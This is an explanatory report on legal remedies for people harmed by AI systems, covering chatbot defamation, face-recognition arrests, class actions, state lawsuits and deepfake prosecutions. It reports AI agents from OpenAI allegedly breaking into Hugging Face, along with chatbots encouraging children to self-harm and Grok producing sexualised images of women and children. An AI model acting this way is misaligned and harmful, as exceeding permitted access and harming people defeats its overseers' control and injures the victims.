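The ruling helps developers less than it seems to, because the plaintiff's facts were so weak. Someone who lost a job after an employer believed a chatbot's accusation would have a much stronger case that a reader believed the statement and that it caused a loss, though the court's finding about care would still be a problem. Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, so he would have to show that somebody else had received the same answer, and OpenAI holds the records.

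Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has stronger facts. It sued Google in March 2025 because an AI summary above Google's search results wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says that customers read this and cancelled contracts, which would show that people believed the statement, and it claims more than $110 million. It also argues that, as a private business, it only has to prove negligence. But the two sides spent much of the first year arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

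Some companies prefer to settle. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August on undisclosed financial terms and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. Few people who are the subject of a false chatbot answer have a large enough audience to get such terms.

German courts offer a quicker remedy for people who mainly want the statement to stop. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok generated a false statement that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court attributed the statement to xAI, which could be fined up to €250,000 for breaching the order. Claimants in Germany do not have to prove fault to get such an order, though they usually do to get damages. US judges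 very rarely ban a statement before a full hearing, because the First Amendment protects against such orders.

In England, a claimant suing for defamation doesn't have to prove that the publisher was at fault, but must usually sue within a year and show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. A single false answer from an AI system to one sceptical reader would not meet that test.

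### Wrongful arrest after a face match

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had linked a poor image from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photo of Williams. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself then picked him out of a set of photographs.

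Victims of a wrongful arrest in the US usually sue the police for violating their constitutional right against unreasonable arrest. They have to show that the officers lacked probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe the person had committed a crime. This is harder if a judge approved the arrest warrant, as in Williams's case. They then have to show that the officer misled the judge or left out something important, such as how unreliable the match was. Officers also have immunity unless they violated a clearly established right, and a city is liable only if its own policies or training caused the violation.

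Williams sued in April 2021, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and a University of Michigan legal clinic. Detroit settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and to stop its police arresting people based only on a face match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. It also agreed to train officers and to review the cases since 2017 in which it had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years. Unlike the Character.AI settlements, this one is public, so other claimants and police forces can use it as a model.

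The case took more than four years from arrest to payment. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff, another Detroit victim, in 2023 while she was eight months pregnant, and she sued that August over a false match. Two years later a federal judge ruled against her, finding that she had not shown the detective lacked probable cause. The robbery victim had picked her out of a line-up, and this identification protected the police even though her photo was there because of the software's match.

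If the Fargo detective relied on more than the match, the city will use that reasoning as its main defence against Lipps. If he hid the source of the match from the judge or skipped easy checks, she has a strong case. The $300,000 that Williams received for 30 hours in custody gives her lawyers a starting point, though the $10 million for her six months is only what she is asking for.

### Who can find a lawyer

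| Case | Filed | Ended | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Settlement in principle, January 2026 | No ruling on liability | Secret |
| Walters v. OpenAI | June 2023 | May 2025 | OpenAI won | None |
| Williams v. Detroit | April 2021 | June 2024 | Settled, with new police rules | $300,000 |
| Woodruff v. Detroit | August 2023 | August 2025 | The detective won | None |

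Few people could pay a lawyer by the hour for cases that last two or three years. In the US most injured people use a contingency fee, under which the lawyer takes perhaps 33% to 40% of any award and nothing if the case fails. This costs the client little in advance, but it means the lawyer decides which cases go ahead.

Suppose a case would cost a firm $150,000 in staff time and expert witnesses, the chance of winning is 50% and the firm's fee is 40% of the award. The firm needs an award of at least $750,000 when it wins to break even on average. The case of someone who lost $20,000 because of a chatbot's bad tax advice would bring in $4,000 on average. A case against an AI developer could cost far more than $150,000, because experts have to examine the model and its testing records, so the minimum award is probably higher. Good evidence lowers the minimum, which is one reason lawyers have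 taken cases with complete chat logs.

Wrongful deaths, serious injuries and large business losses can pass this test, but a wrong answer about a refund, a few days without a bank account or a false statement that one person read almost certainly cannot. A rejected job applicant may have lost a great deal but cannot easily prove it, which also makes a lawyer less likely to take the case. In some cases, US civil rights law makes a losing defendant pay the winner's legal fees, so a lawyer can afford to take a discrimination or wrongful arrest claim with modest damages. In others, a campaign organisation bears the cost, as the ACLU did for Williams, but these groups tend to choose cases that could change the law and turn away many others.

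England's loser-pays rule makes suing riskier, though less so for injury claims than is often assumed. Since 2013, people who lose personal injury claims have usually not had to pay the winner's costs, unless they were dishonest or conducted the case badly. Lawyers can also work no-win, no-fee, with the extra fee for success capped at 25% of most of the damages. Defamation claimants have no such protection against paying the winner, and each side's costs can exceed £100,000. Many of them would do better to seek a correction through the ICO, though it is slow.

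Damages in England are also much lower. If a company's negligence kills a child, the parents can claim a fixed bereavement payment (£15,120 since 2020), funeral costs and compensation for anything the child suffered before death. Parents rarely depend financially on a teenager, so there is usually little else to claim. A family in Garcia's position could therefore win in England and still recover less than the case cost. For wrongful imprisonment, the Court of Appeal's 1997 guidelines started at about £3,000 for the first 24 hours, not adjusted for inflation.

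Such differences help explain why foreign claimants look to American courts. Habib's family waited three months for information from the Lebanese police investigation before he found US lawyers, and his case is now among those before Judge Schulman in San Francisco. US courts can refuse cases that belong in another country, but it is harder for a company to argue that a case belongs elsewhere when it is sued in its home city.

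## Class actions and lawsuits brought by governments

Few lawyers would take a case over a $50 loss, however strong the evidence. A class action is one lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint. If a faulty system cost 100,000 people $50 each, their combined claims would be worth $5 million, enough to pay for lawyers and expert witnesses. The US judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that without class actions there would be no lawsuits over such small sums, since "only a lunatic or a fanatic" would sue for so little. Governments can also sue a company for harming many people, and the victims don't have to do anything.

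### Who is in the group

In an ordinary US class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone affected. The judge must first certify the class, which means deciding that the members' claims have enough in common to try together. Members who do nothing stay in the class, and the result binds them. Some US laws, including the one on age discrimination, instead use a collective action, which is similar but requires people to opt in (Holland & Knight, 2025).

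Opt-in groups tend to be much smaller than opt-out ones. Hackers stole the personal data of about 430,000 British Airways customers and staff in 2018, and about 16,000 of them, less than 4%, joined the group lawsuit in England. Australia's class actions are opt-out, and people charged false debts by the government's Robodebt welfare scheme sued through one.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations such as consumer associations sue on people's behalf. These organisations can seek an order to stop a practice, compensation or both. Each country decides whether its own residents are in the group automatically. The Netherlands includes them unless they opt out, while Germany requires them to register. Residents of other countries must always opt in to get compensation. In 2024, noyb, which brought the complaints over ChatGPT's false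 statements, won approval to bring such cases.

The directive covers breaches of both the GDPR and the AI Act, but it only provides a procedure. An organisation that sued over a breach of the AI Act could get the practice stopped, but would probably need another law to win money.

Britain has opt-out class actions only for breaches of competition law. An old rule of English procedure lets one person sue on behalf of others with the same interest. Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer organisation Which?, tried to use this rule to sue Google for secretly tracking about four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Lloyd v. Google* (2021). It held that under the data protection law of the time, each person had to show financial loss or distress, and losing control of their data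 was not enough.

The court said Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law, after which individuals could have claimed their own losses. But that ruling would bring in no money, so hardly any investor would fund the case. In 2024 the Court of Appeal also blocked a claim on behalf of 1.6 million patients whose hospital records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind. People in Britain who are harmed by an AI system therefore usually have to sign up one by one to sue as a group.

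### Three AI cases

| Case | Claim | Stage in early December 2026 | Money | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobley v. Workday | Hiring software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability | The judge will hear in March 2027 whether it can go on as a group case | None so far | None so far |
| Louis v. SafeRent | Tenant scores discriminate against people with housing vouchers, especially Black and Hispanic people | Settled, with final approval in November 2024 | $1.175 million for the class, plus $1.1 million for its lawyers | About $240 to $320 if everyone eligible had claimed |
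| Clearview AI privacy litigation | Clearview collected people's faces from the internet without consent | An appeal court cancelled the settlement in July 2026 | A 23% stake, worth an estimated $51.75 million in January 2024 | None so far |

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. His case rests mainly on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. This rule matters for AI because a program can learn a bias that none of its makers wanted.

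In May 2025 Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who is hearing the case, provisionally certified the age claim against Workday as a collective action so that applicants could be told about it. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the group was that large because Workday was accused of discriminating on a very large scale, and that its size was no reason to keep people uninformed. Anyone who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and was 40 or older at the time had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

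More than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit over Workday's AI features. If 100 million people were eligible, about 0.015% of them joined. The true share is unknown because only people whom those features had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" were eligible, and most applicants cannot tell whether this happened to them.

In January 2026 Workday argued that US age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California court hearing the case rejected it in 2017. Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claims. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes her decision as a warning to employers. An appeal on the disparate impact question could still end the age claim.

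The bigger dispute is over whether the applicants have enough in common. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse certification of classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. The case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and its own staff decide whom to reject. Workday says a court would therefore have to examine every job separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

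The missing age data is a serious weakness in an age discrimination claim. Workday also makes a much weaker argument, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people joined the case because employers had rejected or ignored them, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software was biased. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants at the two sets of employers would be more useful.

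Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. If she sides with Workday, each applicant would have to sue alone, and very few would. If the plaintiffs win the case, the court may still have to work out who would have been hired, and few applicants can show that they would have got a particular job.

### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays most of a tenant's rent. A property manager rejected her by email because her score from the screening company SafeRent was below the required 443. The email gave no further explanation and she could not appeal, according to the AI Incident Database. Louis and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued in May 2022. They argued that the score gave great weight to debts unrelated to rent and ignored the voucher, even though the voucher made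 the rent more likely to be paid.

SafeRent argued that fair housing law did not apply to screening companies. The judge rejected this argument in July 2023 but dismissed a separate consumer protection claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The parties settled before the costly formal exchange of evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement in its *Final Approval Order* (2024), two and a half years after the lawsuit began.

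SafeRent had the names of more than 18,000 people with low scores, but it didn't know their race or who had a voucher. Under the settlement, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024) by Cohen Milstein, a law firm that helped represent the tenants, an administrator wrote to all of them. To claim money, people had to return a form and either enclose proof of their voucher or swear that they had one and let the administrator check.

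SafeRent estimated that between 3,300 and 4,200 people were eligible. After administrative costs and $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas, a little over $1 million was left. If everyone eligible had claimed, the average payment would have been about $240 to $320, which is little compensation for losing a home. The news report in the AI Incident Database puts the class at just over 400 people. If that was the number of successful claims, the average payment was about $2,500 and roughly one eligible person in ten was paid.

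The lawyers received almost as much as the tenants, though SafeRent paid their fees separately and the lawyers had spent more on the case than they got back. The settlement also bars SafeRent for five years from giving landlords a score, or a recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers unless an independent fair housing organisation has validated the scoring. The court can enforce this restriction. SafeRent admitted no fault and still says its scores are lawful, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

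The claims against SafeRent were easier to combine than Mobley's against Workday because SafeRent supplied the scores itself and had records of who had fallen below a landlord's threshold. Workday's customers configured its features in different ways, and nobody has yet produced a list of the people they rejected.

### The Clearview AI settlement

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from public websites and built a search engine that finds a person from their face. Lawsuits followed in several US states after the *New York Times* reported on it in 2020, and a federal court in Illinois took charge of 11 of them. Illinois has the strongest law, which requires consent to collect biometric data, such as face measurements, and allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. With a class of millions, the damages could far exceed the company's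 value.

Clearview could not pay a large judgment, so the settlement gave the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, payable if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. The class could instead sell its right to the money or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval, if it did so by the end of September 2027. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the settlement in March 2025 (*In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*). Lawyers would take 39.1%, and only people who filed a claim would be paid. A claimant who had lived in Illinois would get ten shares of the money, one from California, New York or Virginia five, and anyone else one.

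At the January 2024 valuation, about $31.5 million would have been left after legal fees. Suppose two million people had claimed: 200,000 from Illinois, 300,000 from the other three states and 1.5 million from elsewhere. The Illinois claimants would have received $63 each, those from the other three states $31.50 each, and the rest $6.30 each.

Two class members appealed, with help from the campaign group Public Citizen. They argued that the deal made victims depend on the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy and did nothing to stop its conduct. Writing for the appeal court in *In re Clearview AI*, Judge Hamilton (2026) rejected these objections. Clearview had already agreed in another lawsuit to stop giving private companies access, and a trial might have bankrupted it and left the class with a small fraction of the value of its claims.

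The court instead cancelled the approval because the people who agreed to the settlement all came from the four favoured states, so nobody had negotiated for those who would get one share. The judges accepted that Illinois residents probably deserved more, but could not tell how much more. They also thought it might be a warning sign that the lawyers had replaced all eight original representatives after they refused the deal.

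The two sides can negotiate again, with separate lawyers for people in the rest of the country. The ruling protects people with weaker claims, but six years after the first lawsuit nobody in the class has received anything.

### How many people claim

In most class settlements, people must file a claim to be paid, and most don't. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, studied 149 settlements for *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) and found a median claim rate of 9%. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, because the largest settlements tended to have the lowest rates. Emailed notices produced fewer claims than posted ones.

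The share of eligible people who claim can be higher when the sum is large and the case is well known. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over software that recognised faces in users' photos. About 1.6 million of an estimated 6.9 million eligible people (23%) claimed, and each received about $400. In contrast, a train company in Britain set aside up to £25 million in 2024 for passengers who had paid twice for part of a journey, and they claimed about £216,000, less than 1% of the money.

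When a settlement fund is fixed, as in the SafeRent case, a low claim rate means more money for each person who claims. If the company pays only for valid claims, it keeps the unclaimed money, so the settlement's headline value is a poor guide to how much people receive.

Authorities can pay victims without requiring claim forms if the company has good records. The FTC sued Invitation Homes, a large US landlord, over undisclosed fees and other practices, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay $48 million. In March 2026 the agency posted cheques to 45,644 people in Arizona, with a median payment of $69, according to ABC15. Victims of an AI system could be paid this way only if the company had recorded whom its errors affected.

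### Terms of service that block class actions

A company can keep its customers out of class actions through its terms of service. In the US, many of these require users to bring disputes individually, before a private arbitrator instead of a court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that states generally cannot refuse to enforce such terms on the grounds that they ban class actions. The dispute concerned $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, a sum that hardly anyone would pursue alone.

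OpenAI's US terms contain an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. New users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days, but few are likely to read far enough to find this out. If a chatbot gave a million paying users the same wrong tax advice, most would have to arbitrate individually.

These clauses have limits:

- The company has to show that the user agreed. A federal judge recently refused to send a lawsuit over renewals of xAI's SuperGrok subscription to arbitration because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough, Bot Mutiny reports.
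- They generally don't bind strangers. Mary Louis had no contract with SafeRent, and most people in Clearview's database had never dealt with the company.
- Arbitration can become expensive for the company, which usually pays most of the fees. Lawyers sometimes file thousands of individual claims at once, and Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after receiving about 75,000. Some companies have since added rules that make such claims proceed in batches.

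Consumers in Europe are better protected from arbitration clauses. In the UK, these clauses are automatically unfair for consumer claims of £5,000 or less, and EU courts can disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts.

### What a data protection breach is worth

People in the EU can sue for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, including non-material damage such as distress. The EU Court of Justice set out the main rules in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to predict people's political leanings. To get compensation, a person must prove that the breach caused them some damage, but the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. National courts set the amount, which should make up for the harm rather than punish the company.

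Courts tend to set compensation low when people lose control of their personal data. In 2021 someone published data on about 533 million Facebook users, collected by abusing a feature that matched phone numbers to profiles. Thousands of Germans sued. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, even if nobody misuses the data and the person suffers no distress. But it suggested that about €100 would be appropriate for loss of control alone. The claimant had asked for at least €1,000.

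Suing individually for €100 is not worthwhile if the claimant has to pay a lawyer, but about six million people in Germany were affected, so the potential total is €600 million. Soon after the ruling, the country's main consumer association brought a collective action against Meta, Facebook's owner. The German court recognised a small loss that is the same for everyone affected, whereas Lloyd had no damages that his whole group shared.

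Someone falsely accused by an AI system should get more than €100, because a falsehood does more harm than the loss of a phone number. In January 2025 the German court let stand an award of €500 to a woman whose phone company had wrongly reported a disputed debt to a credit agency. That award is the nearest guide to what a person wrongly scored by software might receive, and it would pay for little of a lawyer's time. In England the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2025 that data protection claims need not meet a minimum level of seriousness either. Claimants must still prove their own damage, however, so the obstacle to opt-out claims remains.

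### Lawsuits by governments

Each US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue companies under the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The state does not need a judge to certify a class, is not bound by the company's arbitration clause with its users, and usually does not have to prove that any particular person lost money.

Kentucky was the first state to sue a maker of companion chatbots. In January 2026 it accused Character Technologies, whose app also led to the Garcia lawsuit, of exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm while presenting the app as safe. It asked the court to order changes and impose financial penalties. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and more states brought lawsuits in October. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.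 The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

Consumer laws generally set a maximum penalty for each violation. The maximum is $2,000 in Kentucky for a wilful violation, $2,500 in California and usually $10,000 in Florida. The total penalty depends far more on what a court counts as one violation than on the maximum. Kentucky could ask for $200 million if each of 100,000 young users counted as a violation, but only $2,000 if the violation was a single misleading advertisement.

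Penalties normally go to the state. Attorneys general can also seek restitution, which returns money to consumers, but it is usually based on what they paid. Most chatbot users pay nothing, and a refunded subscription would do little to compensate the parents of a child who died. The parents would still have to sue for themselves, though they could use evidence the state made public.

Lawsuits over Facebook's face recognition show how class actions and government suits can differ in who receives the money. The Illinois class action paid people about $400 each. Texas sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over the same kind of software under its own biometric law, which only the attorney general can enforce. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion, more than twice the total Illinois settlement, and all of it went to the state.

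Other government cases have produced orders without compensation. The FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The customers whom staff had followed, searched or accused received no money.

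Discrimination law can do better for victims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for discrimination at work, sued iTutorGroup over software that rejected applicants because of their age. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, about $1,800 for each of the roughly 200 people rejected. That is a good result for people who had only been refused an interview, and they did not have to pay a lawyer. But the software had a fixed age limit, which made the discrimination easy to prove. The bias alleged against Workday and SafeRent is disparate impact, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. For now, people in Mobley's position depend on private lawyers and state governments.

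As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether Character Technologies or OpenAI broke these state laws. Character Technologies' bankruptcy complicates the Kentucky case. US bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a lawsuit meant to protect the public, but the state cannot collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. If the sale of the app goes through, Kentucky may win an order against a company that no longer runs the app.

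## Criminal law

Prosecution is the only route that can send someone to prison, and it costs the victim nothing because the state investigates and pays. But victims have the least control over this route, because prosecutors decide whether to bring a case and what to charge. Prosecutors also need proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they may drop a case that the victim would win in a civil court.

People can be convicted only of conduct that was already a crime when they did it. James Strahler, an Ohio man, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, partly with real and AI-generated nude images of them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Congress made it a federal crime to publish such AI-generated images on 19 May 2025, so prosecutors could apply the new offence only to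 roughly the last month of his harassment. Civil law is more flexible. The tribunal in Moffatt's case needed no rule about chatbots, because old rules on careless statements covered what Air Canada had told him.

Most serious offences also require a guilty state of mind, usually intent, knowledge or recklessness. In English law, recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Carelessness is enough for many lawsuits but few crimes. A defendant's silence also helps the other side less in a criminal case. The tribunal held Air Canada's missing evidence against it, but a criminal court cannot convict on silence alone.

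### A company's state of mind

A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat the state of mind of certain people who work for it as the company's own, and countries differ on which people count. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty if any employee commits an offence in the course of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. Under French law, a company is liable for offences its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. English courts traditionally counted only the company's "directing mind and will", normally its board, which made large companies much harder to convict than small ones. Since 2023 English companies have also been liable when a senior manager commits fraud or another economic crime, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to crime in general.

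All these rules depend on a human being having committed the offence, which is usually not the case when an AI system produces an unintended output. Suppose a chatbot encourages an English teenager to take his own life, and nobody at the developer wanted that conversation or knew it was happening. Encouraging suicide carries up to 14 years in prison, but the accused must have intended to encourage it. The engineers may well have known that a few of the chatbot's millions of conversations would go badly wrong, but that is at most recklessness, which is not enough for this offence.

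Corporate manslaughter does not require proof of intent. In the UK, an organisation commits this offence if it grossly breaches a duty of care, the breach causes a death, and the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of the breach. The main penalty is an unlimited fine, and individuals cannot be convicted of the offence. Prosecutors have mostly used it after deaths at work and are not known to have tried it against an AI developer. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot caused the death, which families already find hard to prove to the lower civil standard.

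Investigators can also look behind a system at the people who kept it running, as Australia's anti-corruption commission did with the Robodebt welfare scheme.

### People who use AI against others

Criminal law works best when a person has used AI as a tool, because the intent is that person's own. Existing offences such as fraud often cover these cases, so prosecutors do not need an AI-specific one. In November 2026 a Florida man was sentenced to 47 months in prison for a fraud in which he used AI to mimic a popular streamer's voice and cheated investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency (US Department of Justice, *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison*, 2026).

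Sexual deepfakes fit older laws less well, since many of those laws covered only genuine pictures. Several countries have therefore created new offences.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US, Take It Down Act: publishing a forged intimate image of an adult | Knowing publication online, no consent, harm intended or caused, and a subject that is neither of public concern nor something the person had chosen to expose in public | 2 years (3 if the person shown is under 18) |
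| US, same Act: threatening to publish a forgery | An intentional threat, made to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress | 18 months (30 months if the person shown is under 18) |
| England and Wales: sharing a real or fake intimate image | Intentional sharing, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | 6 months (2 years if the motive was sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation) |
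| England and Wales: creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking for one | Intentional creation or request, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | 6 months |
| Italy: spreading AI-falsified content | Images, video or voices that could deceive, spread without consent, causing unjust harm | 5 years (minimum 1 year) |

The English creation offence reaches furthest into private conduct. As PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) explains, a person can commit it without showing the image to anyone. The accused can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. Italy's offence, in force since October 2025, covers the widest range of material, including cloned voices and non-sexual pictures. But it requires actual harm, and the victim must normally file a complaint before prosecutors can act.

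The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (US Congress, 2025) counts an image as a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine one, so a crude fake may fall outside the definition, however humiliating it is. According to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Strahler's first known victim noticed that the pictures of her were glossy and mismatched and that the body was not like hers. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether the pictures met the definition.

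The word "publish" causes a similar difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the Act does not define it, and that a court could decide that sending an image to one person by email or direct message is not publishing. US courts may read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. This could matter a great deal, because many deepfakes begin as a message to one classmate or colleague.

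### How often prosecutors use these offences

Strahler was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years for violating the Act, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Take It Down charge concerned an adult and carried at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years came from earlier laws. Police first arrested him in January 2025, and he kept harassing women after his release.

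By July 2026, 14 months after the Act took effect, Beck counted two other defendants. One had allegedly posted fakes of politicians and actresses on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The other, a 20-year-old Texan, had allegedly published about 113 albums of at least 50 women and girls, some made from yearbook graduation pictures. Both cases involve a lot of material on public websites, where the FBI can find it. A pupil who makes one fake of one classmate is much less likely to attract federal prosecutors, who also seldom charge children.

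Experts interviewed for Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute. Under older British offences, police charged a suspect in only 4% of nearly 14,000 intimate image cases recorded between January 2019 and July 2022, according to police data obtained by the domestic abuse charity Refuge. Most of these cases predate convincing deepfakes, but an anonymous fake is, if anything, harder to trace than a photo that only an ex-partner had. No separate count of charges or convictions is known for the English creation offence or the Italian one.

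### The Grok images

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence), let all users of its chatbot Grok generate and edit images, and people used it to undress women and children in photos posted on X, Musk's social network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

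The table shows how authorities with different powers dealt with the same harm.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Added the images to an existing criminal investigation of X |
| January | Malaysia and Indonesia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| January | Ofcom and the European Commission | Opened investigations under online safety laws |
| 3 February | French police and Europol | Searched X's Paris office |
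| 6 February | UK government | Brought the offence of creating deepfakes into force |
| March | A court in Amsterdam | Ordered xAI to stop Grok undressing people without consent, or pay €100,000 a day |
| 7 May | Paris prosecutors | Asked investigating judges to take over the case |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies under consumer law |

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, but their blocks were temporary and applied only in those two countries. The Amsterdam court ordered a change to what the product could do, in a case brought by Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse. Offlimits did not have to prove that anyone at xAI meant to hurt people.

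The criminal case in Paris has moved more slowly and covers more. Itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports that two members of parliament had alerted prosecutors to the images, and that the penalty for this kind of deepfake is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. Prosecutors were already investigating X over other matters, including far-right content and Holocaust denial, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If they do not come when summoned, the judges can issue a warrant that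 has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

In France, formal investigation comes before any decision to hold a trial. An investigating judge gathers evidence for and against the suspects, often for years, and then either sends the case to trial or drops it. No later step in the Paris case is known.

French courts can fine a company up to five times the maximum for an individual, so the company's maximum for the deepfake offence would be €300,000. The European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A large platform therefore risks a larger fine from the Commission, but only a criminal court can imprison a manager.

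The dispute over blame is about state of mind. The company says that "bad actors" misused the tool and that prosecutors should pursue them (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). According to *csam* (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026), police have arrested several users over child abuse images made with Grok, in some cases after X itself reported them.

Virginia alleges that the images resulted from the company's own choices. Its lawsuit cites Grok's written instructions, which directed the chatbot to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a child. It also alleges that limiting the tool to paying users in January only made the abuse profitable. These are allegations in a civil case, but a criminal prosecutor would also need evidence of what people decided rather than what the software did.

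Warnings also make it harder for a company to claim ignorance. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website in June 2026, months after the company had announced restrictions. Managers could plausibly have failed to foresee the first week of images, but that defence is much weaker for images made half a year later.

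### The complaint against Clearview AI

Criminal law fits Clearview AI better than it fits a chatbot maker, because Clearview collects images of people's faces on purpose. The Austrian data protection authority found in May 2023 that Clearview had broken the GDPR and ordered it to erase the complainant's data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023).

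Fines from authorities elsewhere have had little effect on Clearview AI, so noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria on 28 October 2025. The complaint could expose Clearview's executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act does so for both companies and managers, CyberInsider explains. In outline, prosecutors would have to prove that someone used data they had obtained unlawfully, intending to profit unlawfully or to violate people's right to data protection. The maximum sentence is one year in prison.

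Anyone can file a criminal complaint, but only the public prosecutor can bring charges, and none are known against Clearview AI as of early December 2026. The headline of PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* therefore overstates how far the case had gone. The chairman of the Dutch data protection authority had said that his office would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable.

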